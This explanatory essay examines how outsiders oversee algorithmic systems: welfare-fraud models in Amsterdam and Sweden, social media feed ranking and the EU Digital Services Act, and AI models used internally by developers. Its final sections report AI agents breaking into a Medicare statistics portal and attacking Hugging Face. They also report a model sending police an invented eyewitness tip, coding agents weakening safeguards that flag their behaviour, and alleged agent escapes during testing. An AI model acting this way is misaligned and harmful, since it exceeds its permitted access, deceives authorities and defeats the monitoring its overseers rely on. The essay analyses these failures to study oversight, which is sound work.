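Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports attributes the decision to the return of bias. The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, says the pilot gave positive results on the chosen measures, but the city council ended it because the council shared the concerns of the Participatieraad, a panel representing welfare clients. The panel had worried about bias and personal data before the pilot began. Both accounts may be true, since a council that already distrusted the model would have needed little further evidence against it to end the pilot.

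Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair. Before it existed, caseworkers were already more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and the city knew this only because it had to assess its own staff to develop the model.

Sweden's social insurance agency was much less welcoming. It used machine learning to flag parents who might be cheating on benefits for staying home with a sick child, and it refused to explain the model to reporters, saying this could help people evade the checks. In November 2024 the same newsroom and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of data that a government inspectorate had collected years earlier. The data covered people the agency had investigated in 2017, some chosen by the model and others at random, and the random group provided a baseline rate of cheating for comparison. The model had disproportionately flagged women, people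 with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees.

### Testing the case for secrecy

The Dutch state argued, as agencies usually do, that it had to keep SyRI's risk model secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour. Some of those adjustments would be welcome. A claimant who learns that the government compares her bank balance with her welfare file may declare her savings. But a professional fraudster would use a different bank account, so an agency can sensibly hide its exact cut-offs.

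The state went much further and withheld the model from the court. The judges therefore couldn't confirm the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or check whether the program linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. They ruled that the law needed either some insight into the model or other safeguards to compensate, but they didn't demand full publication. They also noted that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. A confidential review by outside experts might have saved SyRI.

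Other outsiders have examined fraud systems closely without any obvious benefit to fraudsters. A royal commission examined Robodebt in public, but knowing about income averaging is of little use to cheats, who can't change what employers tell the tax office. In a published reply to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) listed kinds of pandemic fraud that MiDAS could not assess, including false documents. The list would have helped criminals in 2020, but the programmes had closed by the time it was published.

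Amsterdam provides the most useful model. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so reporters designed the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the reporters got back totals for each group. This let them measure bias in detail. But the reporters had to trust the city's numbers, which it could have invented, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An auditor with legal access to the records wouldn't have to rely on the city's numbers.

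Amsterdam also published a description of Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register, and there is no sign that applicants used it to cheat. But the test lasted only three months, and welfare applicants are mostly individuals with little opportunity to experiment. A gang testing thousands of stolen cards would learn much more from a published list of warning signs, so publishing the rules banks use to detect fraud would probably be a mistake. A bank could still give its regulator the kind of totals that Amsterdam gave reporters, including how many honest customers in each group it had blocked, without revealing its rules.

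## Content ranking on social media

Social media companies, like banks, worry that publishing their rules will help people exploit them. Twitter nevertheless released much of the code that selects the posts its users see in 2023, and it has released more since becoming X. Outsiders therefore understand the mechanics of ranking fairly well, but they know much less about its effects, which depend on data that the companies keep private.

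### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens X, a program first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the number of candidates at about 1,500 under the 2023 system. The program drops posts that are too old or that she has already seen. A machine-learning model then uses her past behaviour to predict how likely she is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. X (2026) describes much the same steps for its newer system, in which the chance that she will block or report the author counts against a post.

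In 2023, X's ranking system gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that lowered a reply to 5. The invented posts below show how that cut can change their ranking if the other two weights stay the same.

| Post | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
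| Long explanation of a tax | 2% | 1% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Joke about the tax | 0.5% | 8% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Changing from the old reply weight to the new one moves the joke above the explanation, even though the posts and the reader are the same. The order switches at a weight of about 11.3. The person who wrote the explanation would notice only that fewer people read it, and couldn't tell from that whether the ranking had changed or the post was dull.

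Other platforms use similar methods with different goals. Facebook combines likes, comments and reshares, while YouTube predicts how long someone will watch, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

The weights reflect the company's judgement about which reactions matter, and adjusting them may not fix much. In Li and Gao's data on the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the reactions to posts linking to unreliable sites and 46% for reliable ones. Despite this difference, changing the weights in their simulation did little or made matters worse, because enough likes and reposts could still make up for missing replies. Holding a post back until the model predicted some replies or quotes worked better. As far as anyone outside the company knows, X has not tested this on real users.

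### What users know about it

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015) and found that 25 did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. When they missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or that the friend had chosen to exclude them. Oversight that relies on complaints can't work well when users don't know the software is responsible.

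The researchers then showed each person the posts that Facebook had left out. Many were surprised and angry at first, especially when the missing posts came from close friends or family, but by the end most were satisfied with their feeds. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before learning of the filter, and they tended to use Facebook more actively. This is evidence that people don't penalize AI for long after they discover it. But the participants came from the area around one American university, and each had spent up to three hours getting an explanation that Facebook doesn't offer ordinary users.

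Later research suggests that people can know their feed is filtered without understanding how. *First I 'like' it, then I hide it* (Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) identified ten "folk theories" about how the feed worked among 40 Facebook users. In a 2018 Pew survey, 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't.

Platforms often demote a post they consider borderline instead of deleting it, and the person who posted it can't easily tell whether it was demoted or just unlucky. In a simulation by Narayanan, making people 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach to a tenth.

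### Facebook's Trending list

In 2016 Facebook responded to a political backlash by giving software more control over Trending, a short list of news topics that everyone could see, separate from the main feed. Software detected sudden rises in the number of posts about a subject and queued those subjects for review. Contractors then discarded junk, such as "#lunch", which rose every day around noon, and wrote a description of each topic they kept.

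On May 9 the website Gizmodo published a former worker's claim that the team "routinely suppressed" conservative news. Reuters' *Facebook 'Trending' Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016) described the reaction. The chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee demanded answers, and Facebook (2016) replied that it had studied more than 3,000 decisions and found that reviewers accepted liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. It still agreed that reviewers would stop using lists of news outlets to check and promote topics. They could also no longer set a topic aside because its source was "unreliable", since that gave them too much discretion.

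In August Facebook went further and stopped having people write the descriptions. Facebook's *Search FYI* said the company had always hoped to automate more of Trending but was acting "sooner given the feedback" from earlier that year. Facebook dismissed the editors and put engineers in charge of the remaining checks. According to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, Facebook had told the editors to verify topics independently, but it told the engineers to accept almost any topic with three recent articles from any source.

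Within days the list promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. The story stayed up for hours, according to Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016). Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reports Facebook's explanation that its editors had approved the story because they thought it was real. The Washington Post then watched the list on four accounts during working hours for about three weeks and found five fake stories and three that were badly inaccurate.

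Facebook said that public criticism made it automate faster, which companies rarely say. But the critics were angry at human editors, so Facebook was not moving an AI out of sight to escape them. It announced the change, and the list stayed public, so reporters could keep checking it. The episode is better evidence of a related danger, that a company may remove whatever its critics can blame and lose the useful work it did. The editors were an easy target because a reporter could find one and ask what the team had left out. The new rule, that three articles from anywhere were enough, also affected which political stories people saw, but critics could no longer blame an editor's bias.

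One episode can't show how often this happens. Nobody had counted the false stories that got past the editors, so it's unclear how much worse the list became. The looser rules may have done more damage than the software, because the people still checking topics might have stopped the Kelly story under the old instructions. Facebook would probably have automated the list eventually anyway, because it wanted to offer Trending in more countries and handwritten descriptions would have made that difficult.

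In 2017 Facebook began showing everyone in a region the same Trending topics (Facebook, 2017, *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*). As a side effect, this made the list easier for outsiders to check. Facebook removed Trending the next year. *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) says that people found it less and less useful and that it accounted for under 1.5% of clicks to news publishers. Facebook kept the main feed, which mattered far more and had never had a team of editors whom critics could accuse.

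### How outsiders learned what ranking does

In June 2014, Facebook researchers published an early study of the feed's effects on users. For one week in 2012, in an experiment on 689,003 people, they had hidden some positive posts from some users and some negative posts from others. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about 0.1%. Many people were furious that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. Companies constantly test changes to their products, and Facebook was criticized for a test it chose to publish. That July, a group of ethicists led by Michelle Meyer warned in *Nature* that such criticism would drive this kind of research underground.

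That prediction is a smaller version of the claim that backlash pushes AI out of view, applied to research results. It was only partly right, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, later worked with academics on large experiments during the 2020 US election. Nobody outside the company can say how many other results it decided not to publish after 2014.

In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked thousands of the company's internal documents. They showed that in 2017 Facebook had started giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Users who found their feeds infuriating had no way of knowing about this weighting. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero, and users saw less misinformation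 without becoming less active.

Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without the company's help. Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts from their ranked feed and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

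A browser extension can also change the order of posts after the platform has sent them. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used one for a week to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. Volunteers' feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when they saw less of this material, and about two points colder when they saw more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 people in 2024. It reports reduced polarisation and significant effects on users' experience and time spent on the platforms.

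Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, according to a passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect, probably because people had begun following conservative activists through the ranked feed and kept following them afterwards (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, 2026).

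Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that the experiments academics ran with Meta in 2020 also failed to reduce polarised attitudes, whether they showed people fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. These results don't necessarily conflict with Piccardi's, because replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, whereas his team targeted the hostile posts directly.

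Outsiders took years to produce these estimates, and a company can make them obsolete by changing a ranking weight. Such extensions are also limited to web browsers, while most people use social media through phone apps.

### What published code leaves out

A platform's published code may not show everything the platform does. For *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied the code that X released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source. In 13 places, they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and the addition of X's language model, Grok, made inspection harder. Some of the published code was no longer in use, so an auditor who didn't check for this could have spent weeks studying rules that had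 no effect on users.

The code Twitter released in 2023 did not include even the ranking weights, which Twitter stored elsewhere and had to publish separately, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In that article, Narayanan argues that the training data matters more than the code because the model learns its patterns from the data.

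PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk promised to release the code for X's new algorithm and to publish an updated version every four weeks. The May version includes a small trained model that anyone can run, which is an improvement on the 2023 release. But X also says that it has removed every hand-written feature and most other rules of thumb, and that it now relies on a Grok-based model to rank posts. Outsiders have less code to read and can learn less from it about why one post ranks above another.

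### The Digital Services Act

X publishes its code voluntarily and could stop at any time. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some openness from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Who gets the benefit |
|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria in plain language | Users |
| Offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling | Users |
| Assess the feed's risks to matters such as elections, public health and children, and reduce them | Regulators |
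| Explain the design and logic of the ranking system on demand | Regulators |
| Provide non-public data needed to study those risks | Researchers whom regulators have vetted |

The explanation for users is the weakest of these, because "Replies count more than likes" would be true under either weight in the tax example, even though the two posts change places. Letting users turn profiling off also helps researchers, who can compare the feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did. When a platform demotes a post for breaking its rules, the DSA also requires it to give the author reasons, much as an American lender must when it refuses credit.

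The European Commission has begun to use risk assessments, which are a form of inspection-driven oversight. On November 5, 2026, it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). When someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more, even if the videos are harming them. Inspections matter more than complaints here because users may never complain about videos they chose to keep watching. The Commission says that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough about it. TikTok disputes the findings and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

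In July, the European Commission objected to the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. On December 3 it issued another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Mandatory reports helped by letting officials compare what Meta wrote from year to year.

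The process is slow, however. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The TikTok finding is also preliminary, so the Commission has criticized in detail how TikTok ranks videos but has not yet used the DSA to force the company to change its ranking.

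### Access that researchers lost

While the EU was creating new rights to data, the companies were closing older and simpler ways to get it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and largely shut down research through its data interface around the time it published its code in 2023. As a result, outsiders lost the easiest way to study the effects of the formula they could now read.

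Facebook's most useful tool for outsiders was CrowdTangle, which showed how many reactions public posts received. In 2020 a *New York Times* reporter used it to publish daily lists of the links with the most engagement on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Executives complained that the lists misrepresented what most people saw, and they were partly right, because a post can attract many comments without reaching a large audience. Meta broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

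Embarrassment probably contributed to Meta's decision to shut down CrowdTangle. If so, a backlash made ranking harder to oversee without moving it into a less visible role. Meta gave other reasons, saying that the replacement, the Meta Content Library, had more complete data and was better suited to new regulations. The library does show how many people viewed a post, which CrowdTangle did not. But users have to apply for access, and Meta limited it to academic and nonprofit researchers, which excluded most newsrooms.

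The DSA could eventually provide much better evidence than CrowdTangle did, because vetted researchers can request data that companies never made public. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, but they must belong to a research organisation, show that their project concerns risks in the EU and wait for a regulator to approve the request. By contrast, a reporter who noticed a false story spreading on Facebook in 2020 could look it up on CrowdTangle that afternoon.

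The Commission has also tried to protect researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The fine may persuade other companies to keep their data open in Europe, but American researchers studying an American election have no comparable law to rely on.

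## Advanced models at work out of public view

AI companies use some models only internally, to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Because only employees use these models, outsiders cannot study them by recruiting volunteers, as researchers can with people's feeds when they lose access to a platform's data. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search", although newer systems could do much more.

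### Why internal use grows

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed figures on its internal deployment, including estimates of how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

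OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

The growth in use is harder to dismiss. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. In mid-August the figure was just over $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September. By then agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than the humans worked. Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent that fails at a task all night still adds to the total.

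In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher told OpenAI that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. A company whose staff value agents this much will keep using them whatever the public thinks. Public opinion also does not explain the timing of the growth in agent use well. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, while the median researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled in about two months. Opposition to data centres rose in 2026, but that gives a company no reason to prefer internal agents, which also need data centres.

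Some of the worry about this growth comes from inside OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### Reasons for keeping a model inside

When leading developers withhold a model or limit it to their own staff, they usually cite security, cost or competition. None appears to have said it did so because the public would object. If backlash were pushing advanced models out of sight, at least one developer should have acted for that reason.

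In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted research on it to more secure environments. In 2019 the company had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. In April 2025 it announced that it would drop GPT-4.5 from its service for developers, less than two months after launch, because a newer model did much the same work more cheaply. Competition has mostly affected what companies reveal about their models. OpenAI named it as one reason for not describing how it built GPT-4.

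Google came closest to withholding a model because it feared the public's reaction. By 2022 it had a chatbot, LaMDA, that its employees could use but most of the public could not. After ChatGPT appeared that November, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. The executives were worried about wrong answers rather than public dislike of AI itself. Competition then led Google to announce its own public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

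Users have also demanded more access to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

The lack of any admission that companies keep models internal for fear of public hostility is only weak evidence that they don't, because a company with that fear could easily cite security instead. But a model kept internal for security reasons also escapes public scrutiny, so internal use has that effect whatever the motive.

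### Days and months

An earlier episode with GPT-4o shows how quickly the public can expose a fault. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial appeared to like it.

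Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after that attack, and had recorded it by August 12.

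On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agent had retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the response. The Australian public learned of the breach about 14 weeks after it happened, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it at the United Nations on September 23.

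Anthropic took longer to find its incident but less time to disclose it. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its test logs on September 28. The email alerting the police had gone to spam. Anthropic published the incident on October 9, and news reports followed, including ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

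| | GPT-4o update | Medicare breach | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the problem | April 25, 2025 | June 19, 2026 | July 18, 2026 |
| Operator knew | Within 3 days | Within 54 days | After 72 days |
| People or agency affected knew | Within 3 days | After 83 days | Within 83 days |
| Who found it | Users | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and these three differ in more than visibility. The GPT-4o fault affected a product with hundreds of millions of users, and anyone could recognise flattery. Each agent incident was a single event that the company had to find among an enormous number of runs. A rare fault in a public chatbot can also stay hidden for months, as it did in Adam Raine's case. Internal work can also cause alarm within weeks. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and OpenAI was restricting its training systems by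 July 20.

The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it omits incidents that nobody has found. Both agents left traces on somebody else's computer, but a model that gave its developer subtly bad research advice would leave no outside victim to notify.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. If so, about two-thirds were missing from public view. The state also accuses the company of deceptive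 safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

### Failures that users don't mention

Public use gives less warning of problems than the GPT-4o case suggests. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. Something went wrong in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures and gave one in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed.

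Many of these users left. Others got a plausible answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask, or accepted a confident but false answer. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can tell when code doesn't work.

The researchers had two AI models judge whether each conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. The models agreed 94% of the time, but this shows consistency more than accuracy, since both worked from the same short summaries of warning signs instead of the conversations. When the models read only the conversations, agreement fell to 86%.

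The 79% also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they couldn't object to the reply in a later one. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The method also can't detect complaints made elsewhere, so someone who closed ChatGPT in April 2025 and posted a screenshot of its flattery would count as silent.

To see whether the pattern would persist, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old questions to four newer models. Failures fell from about 42% of answers to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, but the continued invisibility is much weaker evidence that the pattern persists, because no user was there to reply to the new answers.

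Even with these reservations, a developer that waits for complaints will miss many of its chatbot's mistakes. A developer that moves a model from public to internal use therefore loses complaints that reveal common, easily recognised faults but often miss subtle ones.

### A model inside another company's product

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google was one of its contractors. When Google employees learned about the work in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

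The protest counts as backlash because Google lost staff and goodwill over it. Google withdrew from the project, but the Pentagon continued it. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that another contractor would take over, and that it could still run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Business Insider reported that the data company Palantir had taken over Google's role by the end of that year. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets.

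Maven supports the claim better than most of the commercial cases, since resistance changed the supplier while the AI stayed in use. But the project was obscure from the start, so resistance didn't move AI from a public task to a hidden one. The change of supplier probably reduced internal scrutiny. Thousands of Google employees were willing to object, whereas Palantir's leaders openly championed military work and people joined the company knowing that. The protest's effect on Google also faded. In February 2025 the company dropped its post-protest promise not to build AI for weapons.

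By 2026 Maven had another supplier, Anthropic, whose Claude model it reportedly ran during the war on Iran that began on February 28. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

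Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

His ignorance is believable, because a supplier doesn't automatically have access to what a customer does on a classified network. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, Palantir knows how its product uses Claude, and the military knows which recommendations officers followed. An inspector at any one of the three would see only part of the process. SCHUFA and the German bank similarly divided responsibility for a credit score, but a court could order them to explain it to the applicant. The families in Minab have no comparable way to get an explanation. Rules that require developers to report incidents also do little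 here, because a developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

### Rules that don't wait for a complaint

Chatbot laws mostly concern what a user sees, but three newer sets of rules apply to the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles it, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

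| Measure | Does it reach internal use? | Who receives the information | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | Yes, for a few severe kinds | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 53 summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | The same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
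| RAISE Act incident reports | Yes, for much the same kinds | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code incident reports | Doubtful for a model that the company never releases | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
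| EU register of the most powerful models | Doubtful for a model that the company never releases | European Commission, which publishes a list | Two weeks after a model meets the threshold |
| New York register of large developers | Lists companies, not what they run internally | The same New York office | Every two years |
| Outside testing under the EU code | Mainly for models heading for release | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Before release |
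| Whistleblower protection in SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general, federal authorities or a manager | No deadline |

SB 53 is the most useful of these for overseeing internal deployment. A large developer must publish how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight, and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. But the developer does the assessments itself, and the summaries stay confidential.

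The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer counts only if this materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. The Medicare breach and the false police tip injured nobody, so neither appears to qualify. That may be one reason California's lawsuit relies on older, broader laws on nuisance and unfair competition.

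A broader definition would have helped Australia somewhat. With a 15-day deadline running from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the Services Australia break-in by August 27, two weeks before the email arrived. With New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by August 15. It would still have gone to an American state office, because neither law requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into.

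A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and published it 11 days later, which would have met California's limit. These laws regulate the time after discovery, which is the shorter part of the delay. A duty to review agents' logs within a fixed time would address the longer part, and an inspector could check whether a company complied.

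In Europe the main gap is that the AI Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The code, though, expects signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life, so it covers some internal work on models they intend to sell. A company that built a model only to speed up its own research would have a good argument that neither the Act nor the code applies.

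Outside testing has a similar weakness because most of it happens around a release, when employees may already have used the model for months. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. If the evaluators can see what agents do during training, they could catch a breach like the one in Australia sooner. But the arrangement is voluntary, and OpenAI could end it.

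Whistleblowers can expose more than any of these reports, as Google's employees did with Maven. SB 53 protects staff who warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer who found an alarming log might not qualify, and most of the Google staff who objected to Maven probably wouldn't have. The EU protects a wider range of workers, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act, but this helps little where the act doesn't apply.

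### Is background work easier to control?

A company can arguably control internal work more easily than a public product. Its agents run on computers it controls, and it can record everything they do without intruding on customers' privacy. It can also stop them without cutting off millions of users.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused or restricted internal AI work in ways that would have caused an outcry if done to a popular product. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

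But they imposed these restrictions after the harm. OpenAI said the agent behind the Medicare breach was an internal model without the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A company's ability to restrict a model easily is of little use if the company thinks a model without customers doesn't need restricting.

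Restrictions can also move work to other models. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, computing power used by that class of model fell by a further 59%. Other models made up about 85% of the drop, so total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, judging by these figures. The restriction served its purpose, since it covered a model with possibly dangerous abilities and the other models may well have been safer. But it slowed the company's research much less than the fall in Astra's use suggests.

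Logging worked in one sense, because both companies found their incidents in old records, but nobody had looked sooner. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, far too many for people to read, so a company has to rely on software to pick out the suspicious ones. If a billion runs included 1,000 serious incidents, a monitor that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000 would produce 990 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones. As with welfare fraud, only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

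The monitoring can fail too. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. Companies are also giving agents more of the monitoring, and monitoring training runs is among the tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeed most often. This saves people a lot of tedious work, but someone then has to check the monitoring agents.

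Even complete logs would give control only to the company that keeps them, unless outsiders can see them too. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach led Australia to set up a taskforce and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. If that law gives inspectors access to developers' logs, they won't have to wait for a developer to email them. Australia may struggle to enforce this against a company whose computers are mostly in the United States.
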